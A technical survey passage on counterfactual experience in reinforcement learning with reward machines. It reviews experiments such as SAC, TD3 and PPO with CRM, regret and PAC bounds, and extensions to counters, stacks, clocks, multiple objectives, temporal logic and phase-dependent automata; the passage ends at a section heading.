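The long DDPG run on the shuttle supports this reading. A machine for the shuttle needs only two or three nodes, so CRM's batches were two or three times as large as those of DDPG alone. In later experiments at York University, DDPG with CRM learned the same task within 3 million steps. DDPG alone learned nothing in ten times as many steps, so it cannot have failed only because it lacked training data.

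### Tests at York University

*Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, by Sun and Lespérance, reports the first of these experiments outside the original group. They added CRM to two newer off-policy algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. SAC rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task, so it explores more than DDPG. TD3 is a version of DDPG designed to avoid overestimating Q-values. They tested the algorithms on four routes for HalfCheetah, including the shuttle, and three for Ant, a four-legged robot that moves around on a flat surface. Each algorithm had ten runs of 3 million steps per task.

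On the shuttle task, SAC with CRM matched the best performance of DDPG with CRM after 150,000 steps, making it up to 20 times faster. It finished with about 11 laps per episode, three more than DDPG with CRM. It also led on the other six tasks.

In the master's thesis *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, on which the paper is based, Sun (2023) also ran SAC and DDPG without CRM on two of the HalfCheetah tasks, and neither learned a good policy. The learning algorithm and CRM's synthetic transitions both made a large difference.

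HRM did reasonably well on HalfCheetah and badly on Ant. Its options used DDPG, which worked on Ant when combined with CRM, so DDPG doesn't explain the failure. Sun and Lespérance attribute it to HRM's tendency to converge on policies that are good only for the current subtask, which hurts performance more in a complex environment. This seems plausible, since a robot on a flat surface can reach a point from many directions, and more of those arrivals will be bad starts for the next subtask.

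TD3 with CRM failed on every task, while TD3 alone worked on the easier ones, which makes this the clearest case of CRM doing harm. Sun and Lespérance suggest that TD3 with CRM failed because TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates, and so undervalues the actions that move the machine forward. But SAC also uses the lower of two estimates, and SAC with CRM was the best algorithm they tested. They also suggest that the random noise TD3 adds to actions during training steers it away from the best ones, which may be closer to the truth. Poor settings could also be the cause, since they used the same settings for all the algorithms and acknowledge that further tuning might help.

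The thesis includes a fifth HalfCheetah task that the paper leaves out, the chain to F. Sun found that HRM did best on it, as Toro Icarte and colleagues had, and that CRM's transitions had little effect. SAC with CRM seldom reached F and did worse than DDPG with CRM, probably because its constant exploration kept sending the runner backwards. The paper's conclusion that SAC with CRM did best on all tasks therefore holds only if this one is excluded. The thesis had only four runs for each main algorithm, but its result on this task agrees with that of the original 20 runs.

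Sun also tried to combine CRM with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that has no replay buffer for synthetic transitions, so the combined version generated whole counterfactual episodes instead. Their number grows as |U|ᵏ for an episode of k steps, because each step could have happened in any of the |U| machine states. On the shuttle, plain PPO completed more than 5 million steps in an hour, while PPO with CRM completed fewer than half a million in ten hours, making it at least 100 times slower. Neither version learned the task well, and plain PPO earned slightly more reward.

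### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) tested the extra updates more cleanly by running the same Q-learning agent with and without counterfactual updates, using 50 random seeds for each version. Unlike a reward machine, their state machine affects how the environment behaves, not the reward. In a traffic task, for example, a certain pattern of light changes makes the queues grow faster from then on. A step taken before the queues start growing faster is poor evidence about what would happen afterwards, so the agent updates only the nodes in which the environment behaves as it currently does.

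When the agent knew the state machine from the start, counterfactual updates raised its average test return over the first 100,000 steps by 16.2 points in the traffic task, where the best possible policy scores 68.3, and by 3.4 points in a gene therapy task. Corazza and colleagues point out that part of this difference arises because each step updated an average of 5.7 nodes in the traffic task and 2.3 in the therapy task. The agents with and without counterfactual updates did not make the same number of updates, so the comparison can't show whether the gains came from new information or from repetition.

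When training ended at 500,000 steps, the agents with counterfactual updates led by 2.3 points in both tasks. The traffic agents were still improving, so the slower one might have caught up. But the therapy agent without counterfactual updates had practically stopped improving, and its policy was slightly worse. In theory, Q-learning reaches the same optimum with or without these updates, but only in the limit, which is far beyond the length of real training runs.

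*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) points out that CRM can also produce wrong data. Its example is a grid where the agent collects boxes in any order and each box disappears once collected. If the agent later walks over the empty cell, no "box" event occurs. CRM then records that entering the cell achieves nothing in the machine state where that box is still uncollected, although in that state the move would have collected it. This lowers the estimated value of the correct move. It is the same problem described earlier for a coffee cup that the environment state leaves out, and it can arise in any task that uses things up.

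CRM needs a lot of computation for the same kind of task, because the machine needs a node for every set of boxes the agent might have collected, or 2ᴺ nodes for N boxes. With ten boxes, CRM would make at least 1,024 updates after every step. Levina and colleagues propose a method that shares what it learns between these nodes, and report that it scales better than the baseline algorithms in four environments.

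Other results are more favourable to counterfactual experience. *About Time* (2025) found that counterfactual clock readings raised returns in machines with time limits. Learning a model of the environment reduces the experience needed by much more. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* introduces QR-MaxRM, which has access to the reward machine and estimates what each action does. In the reported tests, it needed about a hundredth of the experience of the best published alternatives, and in one case a thousandth. In the office environment, those alternatives included QRM.

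A model helps because CRM passes values back only when the agent takes another real step, whereas an agent with a model can calculate the value of a whole route as soon as it knows where each move leads. However, QR-MaxRM handles only discrete actions, so it could not choose the continuous forces on HalfCheetah's joints.

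## What theory says about the saving in experience

The experiments don't show how much of CRM's lead comes from new information and how much from extra updates. CRM's convergence theorem can't answer this question, because it describes the limit of infinite training. But researchers have proved results about finite training for other algorithms that use a reward machine, mostly ones that build a model of the environment. These proofs rely mainly on counting how many separate things the agent has to learn.

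### Regret and the number of pairs

Regret is the reward an agent loses because it is still learning. If the best policy collects an average reward of g* per step, the regret after T steps is T × g* minus the reward the agent collected. Suppose the office patrol task gives a reward of 1 per lap and the fastest lap takes 40 steps. Over 100,000 steps the best policy collects 2,500, so an agent that collects 1,800 has a regret of 700. In episodic tasks, regret is the gap between the best policy's expected return and the agent's, summed over all episodes.

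A regret bound is an upper limit on this loss that usually holds with high probability. Many bounds grow as √(NT), where N is the number of state-action pairs and T is the number of steps. The square root comes from sampling error. After n tries of an action in a state, the agent's estimate of where the action leads is off by roughly 1/√n. If the T steps are spread evenly over the N pairs, each pair gets T/N tries, so the agent loses roughly √(N/T) per decision and √(NT) over all T decisions.

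A learner that treats every pair (s, u) as an unrelated state has N = QOA state-action pairs to learn about, where Q is the number of machine states (not a Q-value), O the number of environment states and A the number of actions. For the four-node patrol, N is 1,728, the number of entries in the cross-product baseline's table. But the machine state doesn't affect which environment state an action leads to, so a learner that pools its experience across machine states has only OA = 432 pairs to learn about.

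| With all constants set to 1 | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, N | 1,728 | 432 |
| Regret after a million steps, √(NT) | 41,569 | 20,785 |
| Steps until the average loss per step is 0.01, N/0.01² | 17.3 million | 4.3 million |

Pooling halves the regret and cuts the number of steps to a quarter. Only these ratios are meaningful, because real bounds also include large constants and terms for other features of the task.

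### Learning the office and the machine separately

*Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) proved the first regret bounds that use the machine's structure. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) extended them to probabilistic reward machines, in which the same event can lead to different nodes. For example, an item may not be ready when a warehouse robot reaches the pickup point, so reaching it sometimes moves the machine to "carrying" and sometimes leaves it where it is.

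Their algorithm, UCRL-PRM, can see the current machine state but doesn't know the machine's transition rules in advance. It keeps two sets of counts. One records where each action leads from each environment state, whatever the machine state was. The other records where each event leads from each machine state, wherever in the building it happened. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Use the counts to work out a range for each probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high probability.
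2. Among all the models that fit these ranges, find the one that allows the highest average reward, and the policy that achieves it.
3. Follow that policy until one of the counts has doubled.

This approach is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent either collects the reward it expected or gathers data about the part of its model that was too optimistic. A step down from (4, 5) without coffee also narrows the range for the same step with coffee, so the agent has less reason to go back and check.

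The bounds below leave out logarithmic factors. D is the diameter of the cross-product, the expected number of steps on the best route between the two pairs (s, u) that are hardest to connect. E is the largest number of events that matter in any one node. K and K′ are the largest numbers of environment states and machine states that can come next, and K″ is at least as large as either.

| Type of range | Ignoring the structure | UCRL-PRM |
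|---|---|---|
| Simple | D × QO√(AT) | D√((O²A + Q²E)T) |
| Adjusted for variance | D√(QOAK″T) | D√((OAK + QEK′)T) |

In a patrol without decorations or slippery floors, each move has one outcome and each node has one event that matters, so E and all three Ks can be set to 1. The second row then compares √1,728 with √436. Of the 436, 432 come from the office and 4 from the machine, so not knowing the machine's rules adds almost nothing to the total.

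The first row gives a ratio of about 4 instead of 2, which would mean one-sixteenth as many samples. Part of that ratio comes from a loose bound for the other learner. With better ranges and large T, Bourel and colleagues put the guaranteed gain for ordinary, deterministic machines at √Q, which is 2 for the patrol.

### Longer machines still cost more

Q no longer appears in the main term for the office, but the diameter D usually grows with the machine. Bourel and colleagues also prove that any algorithm, even one that is given the machine, has expected regret of at least a constant times √(DOAT) on some tasks with deterministic machines. Their proof applies when D is at least Q(6 + 2 log_A O), or about 51 steps for four nodes in the office. Doubling the number of nodes therefore doubles the smallest diameter the proof allows. The extra regret comes from longer trips through the task, since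 an agent that pools its experience doesn't have to learn the building again for each node.

When every move has a single outcome, the upper bound for UCRL-PRM is roughly D√(OAT), where D is the diameter. This is √D times the lower bound, or about 7 times at a diameter of 51.

For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues narrow the gap in some tasks by replacing D with a smaller distance. A single step can only take the machine to certain nodes, so only the distances between pairs involving those nodes matter. In their example, the nodes form a ring, and the agent can move the machine one place in either direction from one of two locations. With 20 nodes and a 10% chance per step of changing location, the full diameter is about 101 steps, but the smaller distance is at most about 21. This helps little in the office patrol, because its ring runs one way and an agent that has just left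 a node needs a whole lap to return.

### A matching bound when the machine is known

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) assumes that the agent knows the machine, including its probabilities, and that every episode has H steps. Its algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, estimates only where actions lead in the environment. It combines these estimates with the machine's known rules to compute a value for every pair (s, u), and adds a bonus for uncertainty to each value.

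UCBVI-PRM differs most from a general-purpose algorithm in its bonus. For each possible next environment state, it averages the future value over the machine states that might come next, which takes no samples because their probabilities are known. The only uncertainty left is about the next environment state, so the bonus for an action in a given environment state shrinks as the agent tries that action there more often, whatever the machine state.

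Leaving out logarithms, the regret is at most

√(HOAT) + H²O²A^(3/2) + H√T

Q appears only inside the logarithms. When T is at least H³O³A² and OA is at least H, the first term dominates and matches the known lower bound for deterministic machines.

These conditions are hard to meet even for a toy office, where H = 100 requires T to be about 20 trillion. The full theorem also multiplies the middle term by at least 2,500, which makes it more than 2 trillion. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step can't have regret greater than T, so the theorem gives no information about the first 2 trillion steps. By comparison, QRM learned four office tasks in 50,000 steps. The theorem describes how regret grows as tasks get larger, but it can't be used to predict how long training will take.

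Lin and Zhang also consider an agent that explores before anyone has chosen a reward. For each environment state, it learns a policy that visits that state as often as possible, then collects data with a random mix of these policies. The data yields a model accurate enough to plan for any reward machine, or any other reward that depends on history. The number of episodes needed grows as O⁵A³H²G²/ε², where G is the largest possible return and ε the error allowed from the model. For the office, O⁵A³ alone is nearly a trillion.

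### Does ignoring the machine really cost twice as much?

Lin and Zhang state that a general-purpose algorithm on the cross-product can't do better than √(HQOAT), which would make the factor of √Q a proven difference in performance. They rely on a general lower bound that Auer, Jaksch and Ortner derived from constructed hard problems. But Bourel and colleagues point out that these problems are not the cross-product of any reward machine, because their transitions don't split into an environment part and a machine part. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to these cross-products.

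Bourel and colleagues are right about this, so the factor of 2 for the office compares two upper bounds. A learner that ignores the structure might do better on reward-machine tasks than its upper bound suggests, although there is no obvious way it could. In Lin and Zhang's warehouse tests, UCBVI-PRM had lower regret than the same kind of algorithm run on the cross-product, and the gap was wider in larger warehouses.

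A more direct check comes from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, which introduces QR-Max. Its guarantee is of a type known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct": with high probability, all but a limited number of steps follow a nearly optimal policy. The limit grows with

OA × m + OQ × m′

where m is the number of tries after which the agent treats an action's effects as known, and m′ is the same for the machine's moves. In the experiments m was 39 and m′ was 1, which gives 17,280 for the patrol. R-Max, the older algorithm that QR-Max extends, has to learn QOA × m = 67,392 on the cross-product, about 3.9 times as many.

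The measured training steps in the 12-by-9 office, with moves that sometimes slip, fit this count fairly well:

| Task | Working nodes | R-Max | R-Max with counterfactual steps | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 59,691 | 21,777 | 30,376 | 10,964 |
| Mail | 2 | 77,797 | 26,232 | 27,619 | 9,339 |
| Coffee and mail | 4 | 155,347 | 28,682 | 30,325 | 6,087 |
| Patrol | 4 | 103,211 | 26,953 | 29,950 | 6,062 |
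| Patrol, then coffee and mail | 8 | 287,066 | 30,238 | 38,312 | 4,107 |

R-Max needs between 2 and 7.5 times as many steps as QR-Max, and the ratio roughly equals the number of working nodes. Adding counterfactual steps to R-Max removes the difference. This is the best evidence here that reusing each step for every machine state saves real experience, because R-Max plans with its whole model and so gains nothing from repeating updates.

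The last column is strange because QR-MaxRM, which adds counterfactual steps to QR-Max, gets faster as the machine gets bigger, although the office stays the same. It is about 3 times faster than QR-Max on the first two tasks, 5 times on the next two and 9 times on the last. These factors match the number of nodes in each machine, counting the final one, and the two larger maps show nearly the same pattern. This is probably because every counterfactual copy of a step counts toward the 39 tries, so with five nodes, eight real tries would be enough.

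But all the copies share one outcome, so they add no information about where the move leads, and the PAC proof requires independent samples. Much of QR-MaxRM's reported hundredfold advantage over other methods may therefore come from a lower threshold. A lower threshold was evidently safe in this office, where even a threshold of 39 is far below what the proof requires, which is about 12 million tries of each action in each cell for an error of 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure.

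### Bounds for Q-learning

None of these results applies to CRM or QRM, which are model-free and update Q-values directly, without estimating where actions lead. The closest result concerns HRM. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) prove in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* that the mean squared error in the values of HRM's options falls roughly as 1/k after k iterations. The bound grows in proportion to the number of machine states if the agent updates a value only when an option ends, as HRM's high-level policy does. If the agent updates after every action, the direct dependence on the number of machine states is only logarithmic.

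These are counts of iterations, though, and each iteration simulates a fresh run from every combination of environment state, machine state and option. With four nodes and four options, the office has 1,728 of these combinations. The number of samples therefore grows at least in proportion to the size of the machine in both cases. An ordinary agent can't gather data this way because it acts from one state at a time, and Saha and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also assume that the options' policies are fixed, whereas HRM is still training them.

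CRM and QRM appear to have no published bound on the number of steps they need. The QR-Max paper's comparison of algorithms lists none for QRM. More recent algorithms that use the same updates, including those from Corazza and colleagues and from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, have only convergence proofs.

Exploration is one obstacle to a general bound for CRM. If a machine has a single working node, CRM has no other nodes to learn about and is just Q-learning, so any general bound must cover the worst cases for Q-learning. One example is a corridor where one of two actions moves the agent forward, the other sends it back to the start, and the only reward comes after 20 correct moves in a row. An agent that starts with every estimate at 0 and breaks ties at random needs about 2 million steps to find the reward, and each extra cell doubles that. The model-based algorithms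 avoid this problem because their optimistic estimates lead them to try new actions.

A useful bound for CRM would have to assume something about exploration, such as a minimum rate at which the agent tries every action in every environment state. Under that assumption, the pair count suggests that CRM could reduce the experience needed by up to a factor of Q, since each try updates the entries for all Q machine states.

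## Counterfactual experience for counters, stacks, clocks and several objectives

After each step, CRM can build a synthetic transition for every machine state, by copying the real step and changing the machine state, because the designer defines only a few states. Some tasks require the agent to remember more than a few states can record, such as how many parcels it has collected, which route it took through a maze or how long it has until a deadline. Reward machines with counters, stacks and clocks can express these tasks, but there may be millions of possible memories, so someone has to decide which synthetic transitions the agent should build.

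### Distances and counters

The smallest extension keeps the same machine states and changes the rewards. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) adds numeric inputs to the machine, such as the distance to a target. The reward for each step is minus the distance to the current target, and reaching that target moves the machine to its next state. CRM still makes one copy of each experience per machine state, but calculates each copy's reward from the distance to that state's target. A step that leaves the agent 2 cells from the coffee and 5 from the office gets a reward of −2 in u₀ and −5 in u₁. The labelling function therefore has to report every distance at every step.

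They also tried a simpler version, which gives a fixed reward r whenever the distance falls and a reward R on arrival. This brings back the problem of bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly. Suppose the agent stands between two targets in opposite corners and may visit either. Every move brings it closer to one of them, so it can collect r forever by going back and forth, for a discounted return of r/(1 − γ). Levina and colleagues show that the agent takes a shortest path only if r is below R(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.1. At r = 0.12, going back and forth forever gives a return of 1.2, which is more than the agent gets by arriving.

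In a Minecraft-like grid, both versions learned faster than an ordinary reward machine. The grid had walls only at its edges, so distance was an unusually good guide.

Counting reward automata, from 2023, add counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. The agent's memory then consists of a machine state and the counter values, and the counterfactual updates have to cover combinations of both. This works well when there is one counter with a simple use, as in a grid task called LetterEnv. The agent keeps visiting cell A until the cell turns into B, which happens with probability ½ on each visit. It must then visit C as many times as it saw A. The counter goes up at A and down at C.

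Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues reran this task in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The counting agent with counterfactual updates learned it, while the same agent with plain Q-learning began to improve only near the end of training. But when a counter stores something much larger than a count, the number of updates becomes unmanageable.

### Stacks, and how much of them the agent sees

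A pushdown reward machine has a stack, a pile of symbols of which it can read and remove only the top one. Its transition function takes the machine state, the current events and the top symbol, and returns the next machine state and a string of symbols to replace the top one. A stack is more powerful than one counter but less powerful than two, which are enough to simulate any computer program.

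The standard example is a maze where the agent must find a treasure and return by the same route. On the way out, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way back, it checks that each move reverses the one on top of the stack, then removes the top one. If the agent went right, right and up, the top move is "up", so the first move home must be down.

Varricchione and colleagues define two kinds of policy. A full policy takes as input the environment state, the machine state and the whole stack. A top-k policy replaces the whole stack with its top k symbols. Routes of up to ten moves can produce 1,398,101 different stacks, but a top-1 policy has to distinguish only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. In the maze, the agent needs only the top symbol on the way home.

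Other tasks require the agent to see more symbols on the stack. In one test, the machine puts between one and five paint symbols on the stack, and the agent has to request the matching number of units of soap. Agents that saw more symbols learned better policies, and only the agent that could see all five learned an optimal policy.

To check whether k symbols are enough, the researchers propose solving the full-stack problem by value iteration and comparing all situations that share the environment state, machine state and top k symbols. If these have the same value and the same best actions, a top-k policy can do as well as one that uses the full stack. The check requires a model of the environment and a solution to the full-stack problem, which a top-k policy is meant to avoid. It is also stricter than necessary, because the situations need only have one best action in common. With γ below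 1, the maze fails the check because a long route home is worth less than a short one, even when the next move is the same.

They compared the two policies with counting agents in mazes of three sizes:

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, sees only the top symbol | learned | learned | learned |
| Stack, sees everything | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, plain Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
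| Counters, counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed |

The counting automaton had to store the whole route as one number in base 4, with a digit for each move. Since it can add only fixed amounts, writing a digit takes exponentially more operations as the route gets longer. Looping over all the possible counter values multiplied the number of operations. The researchers also limited the computing time per episode, so many of the counting agents' episodes probably ended early. Counterfactual updates made the agent worse here because they needed more computing time than the limit allowed.

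The pushdown agents used no counterfactual updates. Varricchione and colleagues leave that algorithm to future work, and it isn't obvious how to write one. If each copy contains a whole hypothetical stack, the next stack is certain, but there are over a million possible stacks. If each copy contains only a top symbol, the new top symbol is unknown whenever a step removes the old one. One compromise would be to keep the lower part of the real stack and vary only its top symbol and the machine state. In the maze, this would mean at most 16 copies per step. Nobody appears to have tested it.

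HRM was easier to adapt. In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, the options received only the top stack symbol as input, while different versions of the high-level policy received one symbol, two symbols or the whole stack. When agents were trained on four deliveries and tested on eight, only the hierarchical ones learned to finish consistently. The top symbol indicates the type of place to visit next, so an option learned for one delivery also works when there are more deliveries to make.

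The stack also helped in a version of the water world where the agent must first touch eight numbered balls and then recall, in reverse order, whether each number was odd or even. PPO with the machine learned this task on both the smaller and larger maps, while PPO with a recurrent neural network improved only on the smaller one. The stack helped because it gave the agent the right memory, whereas the recurrent network had to learn what to remember.

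### Clocks and delays

The timed reward machines in *About Time* add clocks that measure how long the agent takes. An arrow can require, for example, that a taxi pick up its passenger before a clock passes 14. With each action, the agent also chooses a delay d, and the action itself takes one more unit of time. The agent's situation is then (s, u, v), where v holds the clock readings.

If the clocks show only whole numbers, the set of situations is finite, because the machine can treat all readings above its largest time limit as the same. But adding clocks makes the set much larger. One taxi task has 500 environment states, 6 machine states and 17 possible clock readings, or 51,000 combinations. The agent also has more actions to choose from, since it can combine each move with several delays.

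The method limits its copies in three stages:

1. It considers other machine states and clock readings close to the real one, usually less than 5 units away.
2. For each combination, it considers delays that would satisfy the time limit on an arrow matching the events of this step.
3. It computes what the machine would have paid and, in the experiments, keeps the 15 copies with the highest reward.

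Suppose the taxi's clock reads 14 before the move that picks up the passenger. The pick-up then happens at 15, which is too late. If the clock had read 12 or 13, the same move would have finished in time, at 13 or 14. Two of the copies therefore record a successful pick-up, so the agent can learn the reward for an on-time pick-up from a trip where it was late.

Changing the delay alters what the agent did, which CRM never does. It is valid only if waiting has no effect on the environment. In a taxi grid, the taxi and everything around it stay where they are during the delay. In the water world, the balls would keep moving, so a copied experience with a longer wait would put them in the wrong places.

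The filter in stage 3 is more worrying because, like hindsight replay, it selects steps after their outcomes are known and can favour lucky ones. For example, suppose a slippery move reaches a goal worth 10 four times in five and otherwise earns 0. The correct estimate of the immediate reward is 8, but if the filter always keeps the successes and drops the slips, the copies push the estimate toward 10. The convergence theorem in *About Time* covers Q-learning on the combined states, without this filter.

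In experiments on the taxi grid and a slippery frozen lake, agents with counterfactual updates still earned significantly higher returns over 300,000 steps and finished their episodes sooner, averaged over ten runs. The counterfactual updates in this comparison varied only clock readings and delays, so the gain didn't come from imagining other machine states.

With real-valued clocks, there may be no best policy. In one small example, delays of 0 and 1 incur a penalty of 10 and return −3.7 and −4.1, respectively. A delay of 0.1 avoids the penalty and returns 11.13. Shorter delays bring the return closer to 11.3 but never reach it, because a delay of exactly 0 incurs the penalty again. The solution is to group clock readings that satisfy the same time limits and record which whole number each reading is near. "Just after 1" then becomes a single case, and the counterfactual copies vary these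 cases instead of exact times. The taxi task grows from 51,000 combinations to about 1.4 million, although the agent visited only 3,148 of them.

### Several objectives at once

An agent with two objectives may have no single best policy. For example, a robot that can work faster only by using more energy has a range of reasonable compromises. The Pareto front is the set of results where improving one objective would make another worse. In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) write one reward machine for each objective and combine them. A combined state lists the current node of every machine, and the reward is a list with one number per objective.

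The test environment is a 5 × 5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One machine rewards pressing A, B, B in that order, and the other rewards B, A, A. Each machine has three working nodes, numbered 0, 1 and 2 for the correct presses recorded so far. Pairing a node from each machine gives nine combinations, but only five can occur. The pair (1, 1), for instance, would mean that the latest press was both A and B.

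If both sequences can be repeated and each completion earns 1, one press of B gives these five transitions:

| Combined state before | Combined state after | Reward for A, B, B | Reward for B, A, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row also shows why alternating saves presses. The press that completes A, B, B counts as the first press of B, A, A, so only two more are needed.

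The set of copies is still finite, and Aronis and colleagues make it smaller by building only the combined states that some sequence of events can reach. They use the copies to train Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a set of possible reward lists for each state and action instead of a single Q-value. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps, with 30 runs per task.

Counterfactual experience sped up learning in every task. It helped most when the agent could complete A, B, B only once but could repeat B, A, A forever, and so had to choose how many rounds of B, A, A to finish before A, B, B. The agent found all the possible compromises with counterfactual experience, but only a couple without it. The researchers explain that without it, the agent quickly finds one good order, and the algorithm discards the others because they look worse in both objectives while their estimates lag behind.

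The average run time on this task rose from 1.0 to 4.6 minutes, with eight combined states to update instead of one. As in the original CRM experiments, some of the benefit may come from the extra updates.

The results were mixed when both sequences could repeat. With copies, the agent again found the full front, but its policies in the tests covered fewer distinct compromises and scored lower on one of the two measures of overall quality. The front describes endless runs, whereas the test episodes stopped after 200 steps, when many policies that differ over an endless run still had similar results. Better value estimates therefore did not guarantee a better set of policies within the time limit.

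### Temporal-logic tasks over infinite runs

Some tasks are never complete. For example, no finite stretch of behaviour can prove that an agent has succeeded at "eventually reach A and stay there forever, and never touch C". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025), an Oxford thesis, deals with such tasks expressed in linear temporal logic.

The usual tool is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run keeps returning to accepting states or transitions forever. This task needs three states. In the waiting state, the agent may go anywhere except C. At some point it makes a special choice that moves the automaton to a committed state, where the agent must stay at A from then on. Leaving A after that, or touching C at any time, moves the automaton to a trap state that it can never leave.

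CRM's loop still works when the run is infinite because the automaton has finitely many states. After each step, Shao's method generates a counterfactual experience for every automaton state. Suppose the agent is still in the waiting state and takes a step that keeps it at A. For the committed state, the same step satisfies the automaton and continues an accepting run. If the agent then leaves A, the counterfactual experience for the committed state leads to the trap. The agent can therefore learn what happens when it breaks the commitment without having made it. This helps because an agent that actually enters the trap learns nothing more about the task in that episode unless it also gets counterfactual experience for the other states.

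The reward is harder to design here than in the coffee task, because maximising discounted reward must lead the agent to the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Shao argues that earlier methods with such a guarantee leave it unclear how to set their key parameters and need too much experience to be practical. The new algorithm keeps a guarantee of optimality and needs less experience than existing methods. The tests used a gate with random outcomes, a frozen lake and an office grid.

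### Adding hindsight goals

Hindsight replay can supply the successes that CRM lacks when the agent never triggers the event that matters. Olivieri and colleagues combine the two in the following order:

1. Record a trajectory, including the automaton state at each step.
2. Copy the trajectory for each of the |Q| automaton states and recompute the rewards.
3. Apply hindsight replay to each trajectory, using the last state it reached as the new goal.
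4. Put all the results, 2|Q| artificial experiences, in the replay buffer.

Suppose a car must pass a checkpoint and then park in a particular bay, but it misses the checkpoint and stops in the wrong bay. CRM can treat the car as having already passed the checkpoint, but the bay is still wrong. Hindsight replay can make the final position the goal, but the car then learns to stop there without having passed the checkpoint. Combining the two produces an example of parking successfully after the checkpoint. For an automaton with four states, this method adds eight artificial experiences, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of states.

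Olivieri and colleagues compared four versions of DDPG on four parking tasks, with 20 runs each. CRM alone matched the best methods when the difficulty was the order of the checkpoints. It did worse when the car also had to stop at the right angle in a small space, since the agent rarely found that goal by chance. Hindsight replay alone gave uneven results. The hardest task required the car to pass two checkpoints, in either order, and park precisely, and only the version with both CRM and hindsight replay learned it.

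The advantage was smaller with a two-jointed robot arm. No method was best on all three tasks, although the combined one learned faster on two of them. Its benefit depends on a task having both several stages to track and a goal that the agent seldom reaches.

### When the automaton state changes the environment

All these methods assume that the machine state doesn't affect how the environment responds, which is false in the tasks of Corazza and colleagues. In their gene therapy grid, the agent has to visit sites G1, G2, G1 and G4 in that order, with other visits allowed in between. Completing this sequence permanently moves the environment from phase 1 to phase 2. On each ordinary step, the patient's symptom level rises by 1 with probability 0.75 in phase 1 and falls by 1 with the same probability in phase 2.

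A five-state automaton tracks the visits, with states q₀ to q₃ in phase 1 and q₄ in phase 2. Suppose the agent has visited nothing yet and steps onto G4 while the symptom level rises from 5 to 6. The reward uses the new level and is 1 − 6/9, or about 0.33.

| State to imagine | Visits completed | Phase | Valid copy? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | none | 1 | the real step | q₀ |
| q₁ | G1 | 1 | yes | q₁ |
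| q₂ | G1, G2 | 1 | yes | q₂ |
| q₃ | G1, G2, G1 | 1 | yes | q₄ |
| q₄ | all four | 2 | no | none |

The copy for q₃ is the most useful. It completes the sequence, so its target is 0.33 plus the discounted value of being in q₄. The copy is valid even though it ends in phase 2, because how the symptoms behave during a step depends on the phase before that step.

The copy for q₄ would describe something that can't happen, since symptoms never rise in phase 2. From level 5, an ordinary step earns 0.36 on average in phase 1 and 0.53 in phase 2. If the agent learned from such copies, it would mix the two kinds of step and persistently underestimate the value of the cured state, so it would have less reason to complete the sequence.

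This is why Corazza and colleagues copy a step only within the current phase, where Q-learning still converges. The agent also fixes the list of states to update before it sees the outcome, which avoids the bias that a reward filter can introduce. The same idea could fix the earlier example of boxes that disappear once collected. Copying a step between two machine states would be safe if the box in that cell is still there in both or gone in both.

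This rule requires the agent to know which states share a phase, but the paper's main algorithm, TCIRL, has to infer the automaton during training. It finds mistakes in its current guess by using events that can occur in only one phase, such as a rise in symptoms. While the guess is wrong, the agent may make invalid copies. Corazza and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely stops revising its automaton after finitely many changes, and that the final version predicts the phase correctly. In the main experiments, which left out the copies, every agent reached its final automaton within 80,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

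They then added the copies to TCIRL and compared 50 runs with and without them:

| TCIRL's test return | Gene therapy | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from copies, first 100,000 steps | 4.2 | 14.8 |
| Final return without copies | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Final return with copies | 86.2 | 66.6 |

These gains, made while having to infer the automaton, are close to those of the agent that knew it from the start. In the therapy task, agents trained with copies also reached the cure sooner. By step 10 of the final tests, 91.7% of episodes were in phase 2 with copies and 52.1% without them.

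The early gain was larger in traffic partly because the agent spent nearly all its time in a phase with six automaton states. In the therapy task, the agents soon learned to reach phase 2, which has only one state, so there was no other state to copy experience to. When the states in a diagram belong to different phases, their total number therefore overstates how much an agent can gain from copying.

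### Finite, valid and useful copies

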